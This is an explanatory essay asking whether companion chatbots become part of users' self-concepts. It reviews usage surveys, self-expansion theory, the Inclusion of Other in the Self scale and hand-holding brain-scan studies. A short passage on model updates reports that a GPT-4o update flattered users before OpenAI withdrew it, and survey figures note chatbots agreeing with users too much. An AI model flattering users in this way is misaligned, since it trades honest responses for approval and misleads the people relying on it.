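# Do companion chatbots become part of users' self-concept, and what follows if they do?

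## What it would mean for a chatbot to enter someone's self-concept

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing social relationship. Some are apps built and sold for this purpose, and others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that someone has come to treat as a friend, partner or confidant. A person's self-concept is what they believe about who they are, including their traits, abilities, roles and relationships. Psychologists who study couples and close friends argue that people partly include one another in their self-concepts, so that a partner's skills or setbacks come to feel like their own. Researchers have begun to ask whether people do the same with chatbots. This matters in practice because a company can alter or withdraw a chatbot at any time, and losing part of one's self-concept may differ from losing a useful service.

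Replika, a dedicated companion app launched in 2017, grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024 (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Companionship*). Its users design and name an avatar and choose a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. On Character.AI, another large platform, people can talk to characters that other users have made or write their own by specifying a name, a personality and rules of behaviour (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*).

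General assistants tend to become companions with less planning. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts who first asked AI about the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which she calls Teddy, had declared their love for each other. She had not set out to create a companion, and "it just kind of happened." Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant and others used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, so a product's label is a poor guide to whether someone uses it as a companion.

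### Where the character comes from

Every current companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that such a network learns to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the "Assistant". Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. Anthropic is confident that this theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains everything.

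The user or the app maker then adds a persona, usually a written description of a name, a temperament and perhaps a history. The software provides memory by storing text from earlier conversations, or notes on them, and giving the model some of it with each new message. The model itself does not normally change as it talks to a particular person, so without the stored text the chatbot would keep its temperament but have no record of earlier conversations, even with someone who had used it for two years. Together, the persona and the stored text give the user a character that sounds the same every evening and can refer to things the user has mentioned before, such as an argument with their sister.

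The company controls all of this, and it can change the character without changing the user's description or chat history. Researchers at Anthropic have identified patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used a related technique to make one model warmer or colder by degrees for a trial with human participants (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

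Commercial changes are usually cruder. At the end of April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update had been live for about a week. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had been trying to improve the default personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. That August, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, then temporarily restored it after widespread complaints.

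Regulation can have the same effect. On 15 July 2026, when new national rules on humanlike companion services came into force, at least two large Chinese platforms removed the companions that users had built. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), the journalist 姜 (2026) describes a graduate student who could not move any of her chat records elsewhere because another user had created her companion's persona. Some users who could have moved theirs chose not to, because they thought a new system with the old data and memories would not be the same companion.

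### How many people have one

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on what counts as such use. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults in a sample that matched the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had used AI in these ways, 68% had gone to a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and only 5% to AI designed for companionship. Everyone surveyed had agreed to join a study that involved talking with an AI, so people who already liked doing so may be somewhat over-represented. For American teenagers, the same researchers cite reports of companion use as high as 70%.

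*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a US survey from May 2026, classified 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users." The definition was broad and covered anyone who used a language model at least occasionally and had used one for amusement in the past six months. Of the thousand people who qualified, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

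The wording of the questions also affected the results considerably. In the survey's full tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 17% of these users chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" to describe their AI, 45% called it just a tool, and the rest placed themselves in between. Yet 31% of the same people said yes when asked whether AI was a friend, and 42% agreed that their interactions were a kind of friendship.

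Among 1,131 American adults on Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found that 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship freely. Some of that is role-play, and users can write romantic scenes with a chatbot without considering it a partner. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed data on 467 British and American adults who said they talked with AI for social purposes. These users averaged about five and a half hours a week with their companion, which for three-quarters of them was a general-purpose model.

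### Five claims about the user

Researchers define the self differently, so it is hard to know what they mean when they say that AI changes it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, distinguishes six overlapping meanings. The most common, in 59 papers, is a set of psychological needs and capabilities; 30 papers treat the self as a life story. The review illustrates the differences with someone who writes an application essay with AI's help, rereads it and finds that it doesn't sound like them. They might mean that the essay is too confident, that it tells a career story they don't recognise, or that it leaves out what they care about.

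A person's self-concept includes only what they believe about themselves, and those beliefs can be wrong. Every companion chatbot enters it in a trivial sense, because relationships are part of the self-concept. A user changes theirs as soon as they think "I am someone with an AI boyfriend". The more interesting claims go further, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

An invented user may help distinguish them. Ruth, a school caretaker, has talked with ChatGPT most evenings for two years and calls it Ellis. Its tone is dry and unhurried. It drafts her letters to a difficult landlord, and it kept her company the night before a tribunal hearing.

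Suppose Ruth feels close to Ellis. This is the easiest claim to support, since she can say so herself. Researchers often measure closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, a single question in which people choose among seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. A high score is good evidence of how the relationship feels to her, but it doesn't show whether any of her beliefs about herself have changed.

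A stronger claim is that Ruth has taken on Ellis's traits or views, for example that she used to call herself hot-tempered and now says she is patient. To support this, researchers would need her ratings of her own traits from before and after, a shift towards Ellis's traits in particular, and a comparison with people they had assigned to a chatbot with a different temperament. Finding that users resemble their companions would not be enough, because the companion may have become like the user, who need not have changed. In the American survey, 16% of users had customised their chatbot's personality, 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them, and 35% said that it at times agreed with them too much. Researchers would also need to measure views separately from traits, because Ruth might adopt Ellis's opinion on rent control and still describe herself as she did before.

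Perhaps Ruth counts Ellis's abilities as her own and tells people she is good at writing official letters. Researchers could ask her to predict how well she would write one without help, then have her write it. If she overrated herself by more than people who use a chatbot for the same task but feel no attachment to it, the relationship would be a plausible cause. Without that comparison, the result is hard to interpret, since any convenient tool may inflate people's opinion of their own skill. *AI-Mediated Self* distinguishes feeling more capable from judging one's capabilities accurately. If Ruth says "I can handle my landlord," she may be accurately describing what she can do with Ellis on her phone.

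Ellis might also make threats easier to face. If so, Ruth's heart rate, effort or sense of how hard a stressful event looked would differ depending on whether Ellis was within reach. A good experiment would include another pleasant distraction as a third condition. Half of the American users (51%) agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, but that is a recollection with no comparison, and many people would say the same of other comforts. Ellis could also have this effect without changing Ruth's self-concept, as a guard at the door of a building might.

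Finally, losing Ellis might leave Ruth less sure who she is. Psychologists call how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are self-concept clarity. The claim would be supported if Ruth's clarity fell after the loss, measured against her own earlier score and against users whose companions stayed the same. Sadness would not be enough, because a person can grieve and still know who she is. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), for example, reports only that one woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Some of the people 姜 interviewed came closer to the claim when they described the companion as "another dimension" of themselves, but that is a figure of speech, and nobody had measured their self-concept clarity beforehand.

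Only the claims about traits, abilities and clarity concern the self-concept directly. Closeness and comfort under threat may change it, but both can occur without doing so.

### Other names for the same bond

Attachment is one alternative to the idea that a companion becomes part of the self. An attached person seeks out a particular partner for comfort and security and is distressed by separation. Psychologists first developed the theory for infants and their caregivers and later extended it to adults. As Sahandi and Banks summarise it, the partner is both a "safe haven" to turn to when upset and a "secure base" that makes it easier to go out and deal with the world. Ruth could be attached to Ellis without blurring the line between herself and Ellis. She wouldn't have to think that Ellis is a person either. Manoli and colleagues interviewed users who were deeply attached to chatbots but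 denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure, such as the bond a viewer may have with a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Kirk and colleagues apply the term to people's relationships with AI. Sahandi and Banks object to it because, they argue, people and machines really do communicate and the bond is a valid experience, not a mimicry of one. The objection has some force, because a presenter never answers the viewer, while Ellis answers Ruth and can draw on her history. But the term also implies that only the person cares, and some users accept this. One respondent to the American survey wrote, "AI doesn't care about me," and added that it was good at making them feel as if it did.

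The consumer researcher Russell Belk uses the term "extended self" for possessions that people treat as part of themselves, which can include a house, a diary or a collection. This is the closest idea to that of a companion entering the self-concept, and the two are easy to confuse. They differ in whether the user sees the companion as a possession, with no point of view of its own, or as a partner, who is still someone else even when included in the self.

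Each description implies a different reaction if an overnight update leaves Ellis brisk and cheerful. If Ruth was attached, she will miss Ellis most when she is frightened, and another chatbot that writes equally good letters won't console her. If the bond was parasocial, she should react like a viewer whose favourite series has recast its lead. If Ellis was part of her extended self, she may feel robbed and complain that the company has interfered with something she made. She would also find it harder to say what she herself is like or can do only if Ellis had entered her self-concept in the way another person can.

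These can all be true of one person, and what users say won't always show which ones are. After the July removals in China, some users told 姜 that they had no emotional dependence on their companions and were defending their "digital intellectual property". They were describing the companions as possessions. But the new rules forbade services from inducing emotional dependence, so users who wanted their companions back had a reason not to mention love.

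## How self-expansion theory says another person enters the self-concept

The psychologists Arthur Aron and Elaine Aron set out self-expansion theory in a 1986 book on love. It starts from the idea that people want to become more capable, so they look for skills, contacts and ways of seeing things that will help them reach their goals. Learning the cello or moving abroad would count. *Self-expansion motivation and inclusion of others in self* (2022), a review of the model, treats wanting to become more capable as a fundamental human desire.

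A close relationship is one way to satisfy the desire to expand the self, because a partner has things one lacks. Suppose Ruth, a school caretaker, marries a joiner. She gains resources, such as his van and his friends' help. She begins to notice badly hung doors, because she has picked up some of his perspective. At his family's parties she is one of the Kowalskis, an identity she didn't have before.

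A good neighbour could also lend Ruth a van. The theory's more distinctive claim is that Ruth's mental picture of her husband merges with her picture of herself, which the Arons call including the other in the self. Branand, Mashek and Aron (2019) write in *Pair-Bonding as Inclusion of Other in the Self* that partners experience each other's resources, perspectives and identities as "to some extent one's own".

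Psychologists disagree about how literally to take the idea that the self merges with another person. *Self-Other Overlap and Its Relationship to Perspective Taking* (Myers, 2009) sets out several definitions. Robert Cialdini and colleagues mean a sense of oneness with someone, while Mark Davis and colleagues mean, more narrowly, that people use the same adjectives to describe themselves and the other person. Daniel Batson took claims of merging to mean that people can no longer tell themselves apart from the other person, but Cialdini's group denied claiming this. Someone could feel at one with a spouse without confusing themselves with that person.

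Branand and colleagues describe a later model in which people can lose traits through a partner as well as gain them, and either change can be good or bad. Ruth might stop being a smoker, or stop being someone who paints. According to a 2025 review by Emery and colleagues, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Resistance Is Futile*, partners merge and form a new joint self, but they also try to stay distinct from each other. *Self-Expansion Theory* (2025), which reviews 40 years of research, finds solid support for the motive to expand the self and for romance as a main way of satisfying it, but notes that some parts of the original theory remain untested.

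### Money and memory

In 1991 the Arons, with Tudor and Nelson, published three experiments that tested for inclusion of others in the self without asking people how close they felt. In the first, participants divided money between themselves and someone else. They favoured themselves less when the other person was a friend than when it was a stranger, even when they expected the friend never to find out, so they were probably not just trying to look generous. But the result could also reflect fondness, since people can want a friend to have money without including the friend in the self.

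The second experiment is harder to explain by fondness. Participants pictured each object with themselves, their mother or someone they weren't close to, and later tried to recall the objects. They remembered fewer of the objects they had pictured with themselves or their mother than of those they had pictured with the more distant person. The researchers concluded that people process information about their mother more like information about themselves. Familiarity might also explain the result, since most people know their mother's face far better than an acquaintance's.

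### One "me / not me" trial

The third experiment introduced the "me / not me" task, which many later studies have adapted. Married participants first rated how well 90 traits described themselves, their spouse and a well-known entertainer, using a seven-point scale. The same traits then appeared one at a time on a screen, and participants pressed a key as fast as they could to say whether each described them, without being asked about their spouse.

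Zickfeld and Schubert (2016), in *Revisiting and Extending a Response Latency Measure of Inclusion of Other*, explain the logic of the measure with Ernie and Bert, the friends from Sesame Street. Suppose Ernie has rated both of them as timid, but himself as untidy and Bert as tidy. When "timid" appears, what he knows about himself and what he knows about Bert both point to "me". When "untidy" appears, he should again press "me", but if his picture of Bert is partly mixed into his picture of himself, some of what comes to mind points to the other answer. He has to sort out whose trait it is, which takes a fraction of a second. According to the theory, that delay reflects overlap between his concept of himself and his concept of Bert.

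Ernie may answer slowly on one word because he is unsure whether he is untidy, so researchers average over many words. They also need a comparison with someone Ernie isn't close to, because people may answer faster on shared traits whoever the other person is. For instance, most people think of themselves and nearly everyone they know as fairly honest, and "honest" is an easy word to judge. If Ernie's self-concept includes Bert, a mismatch with Bert should slow him down more than a mismatch with a distant acquaintance.

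The original evidence was weak. Only ten people took part, and the difference between matching and mismatching traits gave a t-value of 2.21. Zickfeld and Schubert calculate that chance would produce a difference at least that large in the predicted direction about 2.7% of the time. If differences in either direction count, as they usually do, the figure doubles to about 5.4%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. The 1991 paper also reported a follow-up experiment in which the effect did not appear.

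Zickfeld and Schubert preregistered their predictions and analysis and ran a much larger version online. Their final sample was 339 American adults, each randomly assigned to think of a close friend or a distant acquaintance. Participants rated themselves and that person on 60 traits and then judged each trait twice in the speeded task.

The researchers replaced the simple division into matches and mismatches with a score. They converted each rating to a number between −1 and 1, multiplied the rating of the self by the rating of the other, and halved the result:

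trait match = (self × other) / 2

If Ernie rates himself 6 out of 7 for untidiness and Bert 2, the converted ratings are about 0.67 and −0.67, and the match is −0.22. If he rates them both 6 for timidity, the match is 0.22.

Answers took about a second on average. People answered faster when traits matched, even for acquaintances, so the relevant comparison is between close friends and acquaintances. Matching had a stronger effect for close friends, by 74 milliseconds across the full range of the score. For Ernie's two words, the gap would be about 33 milliseconds wider if Bert is a close friend than if he is an acquaintance. The difference came mainly from mismatching traits, which people judged more slowly when the other person was close. Matching traits took about the same time in both groups. This pattern would be expected if a close friend's contrary traits interfere with the judgment.

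This is much better evidence than the original, though Zickfeld and Schubert call the effect small and advise caution about it. Participants' ratings of how similar the other person was to them also predicted the effect of matching, about as well as their reports of overlap did. The researchers had expected similarity to make no difference, and they concluded that they couldn't fully separate it from inclusion. Friends tend to be alike, so some of what the task measures may be Ernie's accurate belief that he and Bert have a lot in common.

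### Mistaking a partner's traits for one's own

*Confusions of Self With Close Others* (Mashek, Aron and Boncimino, 2003) reports experiments in which participants rated traits for different people, including themselves and someone close to them, and later had to remember which traits they had rated for whom. In a task like this, Ruth might rate herself on "stubborn" and her husband on "generous", then wrongly remember rating herself on "generous". Participants confused themselves with a close other more often than with someone more distant. Zickfeld and Schubert report that these confusions increased with closeness but not with similarity, as we would expect if people include close others in the self rather than merely resemble them.

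A person can confuse two people in memory without changing her view of herself. Ruth may misremember which list a word was on and still see herself as she did before.

In 1995, Arthur Aron, Paris and Elaine Aron compared people's self-descriptions from before and after falling in love. They chose first- and second-year university students, many of whom were likely to fall in love during the autumn term, and asked them five times over ten weeks whether they had. In the first study, 329 students also listed words or phrases that described themselves each time. After students fell in love, their lists changed more than at other times and covered a wider range of topics. In the second study, of 529 students, those who fell in love gained self-esteem and self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to get things done. Good mood didn't appear to explain either result.

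Students' self-descriptions do become broader after they fall in love, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the new material came from the partner. A student who has just fallen in love might add "girlfriend" and "good listener", neither of which need describe the person she loves. Researchers also couldn't assign students to fall in love, and those who did may have been changing in other ways that term.

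In *Where do you end and I begin?* (2009), Slotter and Gardner point out that people can perceive similarity by seeing their partner as more like themselves or by seeing themselves as more like their partner. They studied the second. Partners usually grow together through shared experience, but Slotter and Gardner found that people also take on attributes of a romantic partner they desire before the two have shared much experience. Apparently, wanting the relationship can be enough to start the change. If so, someone can enter the self-concept without a long history together, and a person may borrow traits from a partner they have largely imagined.

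*Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?*, a review of acting and psychology, cites work by Meyer and colleagues in which people who had simulated another person's point of view then rated their own traits and recalled their own memories in ways that resembled that person's. This suggests that another person may enter the self-concept without romance, or even a close relationship. The work leaves open how long such changes last, though an actor presumably doesn't keep a character's traits after playing the role for one evening.

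### Seven pairs of circles

Most studies of inclusion use the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, which the Arons and Smollan published in 1992, rather than reaction times or memory tests. Respondents see seven pairs of circles, with one circle in each pair standing for the self and the other for the other person, and choose the pair that best describes the relationship. The pairs range from separate to almost completely overlapping, and the choice is scored from 1 to 7. The scale takes less than a minute to answer and needs little translation.

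Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, tested the scale on 772 American adults in three online studies. In the first, 200 people rated their single closest relationship, giving an average score of 5.30. The average was 4.74 among the 208 students in the 1992 research, who were younger and had shorter relationships. In the second study, 120 people were randomly assigned to rate the person closest to them, a friend or an acquaintance. The averages were 5.2, 3.7 and 2.3 respectively. Later samples fit this pattern. In *Implications of Self-Other Overlap for Cyber Dating Abuse*, by Parise, Donato and Pagani (2024), 315 young Italians gave their romantic partners an average of 5.18. These figures are useful benchmarks for the scores people give chatbots.

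The third study, with 452 people, compared the circles with longer questionnaires. One of these, the 69-item Relationship Closeness Inventory, takes 10 to 15 minutes and measures how much time two people spent together in the past week, how many different things they did and how strongly one influences the other's plans. IOS scores correlated at 0.67 with this inventory and at 0.79 with a scale of romantic love, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gächter and colleagues also combined several closeness measures into one index, which correlated at 0.85 with the circles.

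That last figure is high partly because the study mixed types of relationship, and any sensible measure will separate spouses from acquaintances. In the first study, where everyone described their closest relationship, the correlation with the Relationship Closeness Inventory was 0.41. But the mixture doesn't fully explain the correlations in the third study, which remained clear within each type of relationship. A newer 11-step version, described in *IOS11* (2023), predicts the results of the longer questionnaires even better.

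None of this settles whether the circles measure how far people include someone else in the self. Gächter and colleagues validated the scale against other reports of closeness, and they describe it as a measure of subjective closeness, whatever the cause. A widow might choose the sixth pair of circles because she thinks of her late husband's patience as partly hers or because she misses him every day, and her score would be the same in either case.

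Myers tested whether different measures of overlap capture the same thing. Participants completed several of them, first for their best friend and then for an acquaintance. Scores rose and fell together within two groups of measures. One group measured perceived closeness, and the other measured how many attributes participants ascribed to both themselves and the other person. A second study, in which participants thought about a stranger, found the same two groups. Trying to take the stranger's perspective affected the two kinds of measure differently. The IOS scale measures perceived closeness, so a high score does not reliably show that the respondent ascribes the same traits to both people.

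Felt closeness can change quickly. In an experiment by Arthur Aron and colleagues, pairs of strangers either answered questions together that called for increasing self-disclosure or made small talk. Those who had disclosed more reported greater overlap afterwards. In *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* (1997), the researchers say they aimed to produce "a temporary feeling of closeness", not an ongoing relationship, though they associate that feeling with including another in the self. One conversation with a stranger seems unlikely to have reorganised anyone's self-concept as much as a marriage might, yet the same seven pairs of circles are used to measure overlap in both cases.

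The scale still has some bearing on the self-concept. In Myers's third study, people who felt closer to a target person shifted their own beliefs further towards that person's, even after Myers controlled for empathy and positive attitudes towards the target. Felt closeness may therefore make a change in self-concept more likely.

### Comparing reported overlap with other measures

If IOS scores reflect something about how people represent themselves, they should agree with measures that are harder for people to adjust to fit their idea of a good relationship. Response times agree with the scores to some extent. In *Relationship Closeness as Including Other in the Self*, Aron and Fraley (1999) found that "me / not me" times varied with the closeness of people's romantic relationships, and that people who chose more overlapping circles showed more interference from mismatching traits. Overlap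 therefore seems to be a matter of degree. Zickfeld and Schubert found the same link in their larger sample, and it was stronger than the effect of assigning people to a friend or an acquaintance. But they report no evidence that the long response-time task has any advantage over the circles. Since they used the circles to check the task, neither measure gives a fully independent test of the other.

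The evidence from memory is more mixed. *Left behind, not alone* (Bi, Oyserman and colleagues, 2020) studied 66 pupils at a rural Chinese middle school. About half lived with their grandmothers because their parents had left to work in cities. These "left-behind" children chose circles that overlapped more for their grandmother than for their mother (averages of 6.16 and 4.97). The order was reversed for children who lived with their parents, who averaged 4.65 for their grandmother and 5.82 for their mother.

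Before they saw any circles, the children judged whether adjectives described themselves, their mother or their grandmother, or just whether the word was a good one. They then took a surprise recall test. People usually remember words better after relating them to themselves, so if a grandmother is part of the self, children should also remember words they judged for her somewhat better. The left-behind children did, recalling 12% of those words against about 6% of the words they had only judged as good or bad. The other children recalled 8% and 7%, which is no real difference.

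Bi and colleagues then gave the task to 117 undergraduates, 56 of whom had been left behind as children. Those 56 again reported more overlap with their grandmothers than the others did, but this time they did not remember grandmother-related words better. In a third study the memory advantage returned, and there was a matching difference in the P3, an electrical brain response that grows with attention and is usually larger for information about oneself. Reported overlap and memory therefore went together in two of the three studies.

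Some researchers use shapes to avoid the associations that familiar words bring. In *Self-Hierarchy in Perceptual Matching*, Zheng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) told 49 Chinese students that, for example, a triangle stood for themselves, a circle for their mother and an octagon for a stranger. The students then judged whether shapes were paired with the correct labels. They recognised correct pairs in 309 milliseconds on average for themselves, 321 for their mother and 356 for a stranger. They told correct from incorrect pairs about equally well for themselves and their mother, but the later brain responses were stronger for the self. In this task, then, the students responded to their mother much as they did to themselves, but not identically. This fits the Arons' "to some extent" better than Batson's idea that the mind can't tell the two people apart.

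Bodily measures point in a similar direction. In *Intimate imitation*, people automatically copied the movements of a romantic partner more than those of a close friend or relative. But none of these tasks isolates overlap as a single quantity. In *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, Lo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether empathy makes people merge with others or distinguish themselves more sharply. Its effects differed across behavioural and brain measures, so relying on only one could easily lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

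### Brands, nature and fictional characters

The other party in the circles doesn't have to be a living person, and people have no trouble answering when it isn't. Zickfeld and Schubert note that researchers have adapted the circles to social groups, God and nature. Marketing researchers have also applied self-expansion theory to brands.

Someone can score high on the scale for nature or a brand without any change in their self-concept. A hill walker who chooses the sixth pair of circles for herself and nature is sincerely reporting how connected she feels, but she can hardly mean that she has taken on nature's temperament, since it doesn't have one. A brand does have a public image, and someone loyal to a maker of climbing gear may come to think of himself as rugged. But he may equally have bought the jacket because he already thought so.

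Fictional characters are a closer comparison, because they have personalities and points of view. Lo and colleagues cite an experiment by Batson's group in which people told to empathise with a fictional person reported more overlap on the IOS scale. In Lo's own version of the procedure, listeners heard an actor play a bereaved student in a recorded interview. They may well have thought the student was real, so we can infer little from the result about characters whom people know to be invented.

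In a 2021 study, Broom, Chavez and Wagner scanned the brains of 19 fans of the television series Game of Thrones while the fans judged how well various traits described themselves, their friends and characters from the series. The ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is typically more active when people think about themselves, responded most strongly when fans judged themselves. But among fans who tended to identify with fictional characters, its responses to the self and to the characters were more alike, especially for the characters they felt closest to.

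The researchers concluded that such people incorporate characters into their self-concept, but the scans can't establish that. The sample was only nineteen people, and fans may feel close to characters who already resembled them. The brain region isn't specific to the self, either. *The science of story characters*, a 2025 review of brain-imaging research, found that nine studies linked the wider medial prefrontal cortex to moral judgement, emotional engagement and following a story. Similar activity for oneself and for a favourite character might mean that a fan has taken on the character's traits, or only that she cares about both.

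Still, the fans in the study knew that their favourites didn't exist, which makes it harder to argue that a chatbot can't be included in the self simply because nobody is there. A chatbot can also tell a particular person that it feels close to them, which a television character cannot do. Branand and colleagues describe two studies of human couples by Tomlinson and Aron, who asked people to choose the circles they thought their partner would choose. The results supported a model in which people who believe their partner is satisfied also believe that the partner feels close to them, and feel closer in return. In that model, closeness depends on what a person believes about the partner's feelings, whether or not the belief is true.

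## Social baseline theory and whether a chatbot can make threats easier to face

Suppose Ruth hears a noise downstairs at two in the morning. If her husband is beside her, she may listen for a moment and go back to sleep, but if she is alone, she may lie awake for an hour, working out where she left her phone. The psychologists James Coan and Lane Beckes would say that having him there is her normal state and that being alone takes extra effort, whereas most people would say that his presence calms her.

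Social baseline theory starts from the fact that an animal has to take in more energy than it uses, so it should avoid doing work that a companion is already doing. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers (2020), in *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context*, give the example of Chilean rats, whose metabolic rate when they huddle in groups of three or five in the cold is little more than half their rate when alone. Beckes, IJzerman and Tops (2015), in *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships*, argue that the natural habitat of human beings is other people, because humans have settled almost everywhere on land by cooperating. According to the theory, the brain therefore expects company and plans its effort accordingly.

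People can share jobs such as keeping watch. If Ruth trusts her husband to wake up when something is wrong, she can be less alert herself. Coan and Beckes suggest that the brain treats a trusted partner's resources as an extension of what the self can do, and they cite the Arons' work on including others in the self. But their claim is about how hard the brain works and doesn't extend to what Ruth believes about herself.

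A rival view is that support helps frightened people regulate their emotions. Ruth would be just as alarmed at first, but her husband would help her calm herself. Parts of the brain behind the forehead, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, are usually active when people control their emotions deliberately. Adding a mental process to a task normally raises activity in the areas responsible for it, so if support adds regulation, these areas should be more active when a partner is there. If social baseline theory is right, they should be less active because there is less alarm to control. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers therefore emphasize experiments in which activity fell.

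This is a reasonable argument against the idea that supported people make an extra effort to calm themselves, but it doesn't show that company is the brain's baseline. Comparing people alone with people in company can reveal a difference, but not which condition is normal. A painkiller may also reduce the brain's response to pain, and that wouldn't show that being on painkillers is the baseline. An older idea, that support makes a threat look smaller in the first place, would predict the same drop in activity.

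### Holding hands in a scanner

The best-known evidence comes from *Lending a Hand* (Coan, Schaefer and Davidson, 2006). The researchers put 16 happily married women in a brain scanner and threatened them with electric shocks to the ankle. They had excluded couples who scored below 40 out of 50 for satisfaction. A red X on the screen meant a 20% chance of a shock a few seconds later, and a blue O meant no shock. Each woman saw 24 of these signs while holding her husband's hand, 24 while holding the hand of a male experimenter she couldn't see, and 24 while holding no one's hand.

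The researchers measured how much more active the brain was after an X than after an O. In several regions that respond to threat, this difference was smaller when the women held their husband's hand than when they held no hand. Holding a stranger's hand also reduced the difference, but in fewer regions. The women found the experience less unpleasant when they held their husband's hand than when they held a stranger's hand or none. Even in this contented group, those with the happiest marriages tended to show the least threat-related activity in three regions while holding their husband's hand.

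The result was less clear for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region that matters most to the argument about regulation. Activity there was lower when women held their husband's hand than when they held a stranger's, but the difference between holding a husband's hand and holding no hand fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

Coan, Beckes and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses*, repeated the experiment with a larger and more varied group, and the main finding held up. The participants were 110 men and women in their mid-twenties. About a quarter brought a spouse, and the rest brought a live-in partner, someone they were dating or a friend. This time, holding a partner's hand roughly halved activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex compared with being alone. It also reduced activity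 in the posterior cingulate cortex, as it had in 2006.

A stranger's hand did not reduce threat-related activity anywhere in the brain, and people found holding it more unpleasant than being alone. It may help only some people, some of the time. In *Soothing the Threatened Brain* (Johnson, Burgess Moser and colleagues, 2013), a study of couples in therapy, a stranger's hand had no effect before the therapy and a limited effect after it.

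The benefit to people's feelings was also weaker the second time. On a nine-point scale of unpleasantness, the 2017 participants gave an average of 5.0 with their partner, 5.3 alone and 5.9 with a stranger. The difference between partner and stranger was clear, but the difference between partner and alone was not statistically significant. A partner's hand also didn't change how agitated people said they felt. Coan and colleagues base their statement that hand-holding reduced distress on the comparison with a stranger, but holding an unseen stranger's hand in a scanner is an unusual situation in itself. *The Social Modulation of Pain*, a review of related experiments, makes the same point and adds that nobody measured how hard people squeezed.

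In the larger study, the researchers asked people how much support they felt they had from family, friends and partners in general. They didn't retest the link with marital happiness. People who felt better supported showed less activity in some brain regions when they held their partner's hand, but not when they were alone. Friends appeared to help as much as spouses did, though each group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

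Some smaller studies have similar findings but add less evidence than they seem to. In *The social regulation of threat-related attentional disengagement in highly anxious individuals*, Maresh, Beckes and Coan (2013) studied 25 people from the same larger project. Holding a friend's hand reduced some threat-related brain activity but did not change how people said they felt. When they faced the shocks alone, anxious participants had less activity than others in several brain regions. The researchers suspect that they had mentally withdrawn from a threat that felt too great. If so, low activity doesn't always mean that someone is calm, and a scan is hard to interpret when it doesn't match what the person reports.

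Other laboratories have found that holding a partner's hand helps with other kinds of distress. In *Soothing the emotional brain*, Kraus, Frick and colleagues (2019) showed people a picture of someone close to them who had died. Holding a romantic partner's hand comforted them and reduced the response of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to threats of shock. In a pain experiment by Master and colleagues, women found pain less unpleasant when they held their partner's hand than when they held a stranger's hand or an object. They reacted to random beeps equally quickly in all three conditions, so their partner probably wasn't just distracting them.

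### When the shock is meant for a friend

None of this shows that the supporter has become part of the self, since people may relax beside anyone they trust. A more direct test is to threaten the other person, as Beckes, Coan and Hasselmo (2013) did in *Familiarity promotes the blurring of self and other in the neural representation of threat*. They scanned participants while they, a friend or a stranger faced the threat of a shock.

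Earlier studies of empathy had mostly looked for brain regions that were active, on average, both when people were in pain and when they saw someone else in pain. Beckes and his co-authors point out that a region can be active in both cases even if the people who react most to their own pain are not the ones who react most to someone else's. They therefore tested whether the two responses were correlated across people. In several regions, including the anterior insula, people who responded strongly to a threat to themselves also responded strongly to a threat to their friend. They found no such relationship for threats to strangers.

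*Communal Coping in Couples With Health Problems* (Rentscher, 2019) reports that people in the study who chose more overlapping circles on the IOS scale responded more strongly to a threat to their friend, but not to a threat to a stranger. This suggests that reported overlap has some connection with how people react to danger. If they had also responded more strongly to the threat to a stranger, the result might only mean that some people are jumpier than others. Responses to threats to oneself and to a partner were again correlated in a later conference poster from Coan's university, *Self–Other Overlap in Threat-Responsive Brain Regions As a Function of Familiarity* (Medina-DeVilliers, 2017).

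The researchers describe this as a blurring of self and other, but fear for someone you love could produce much the same pattern. Ruth might dread a shock to her friend's ankle almost as much as one to her own without confusing herself with her friend.

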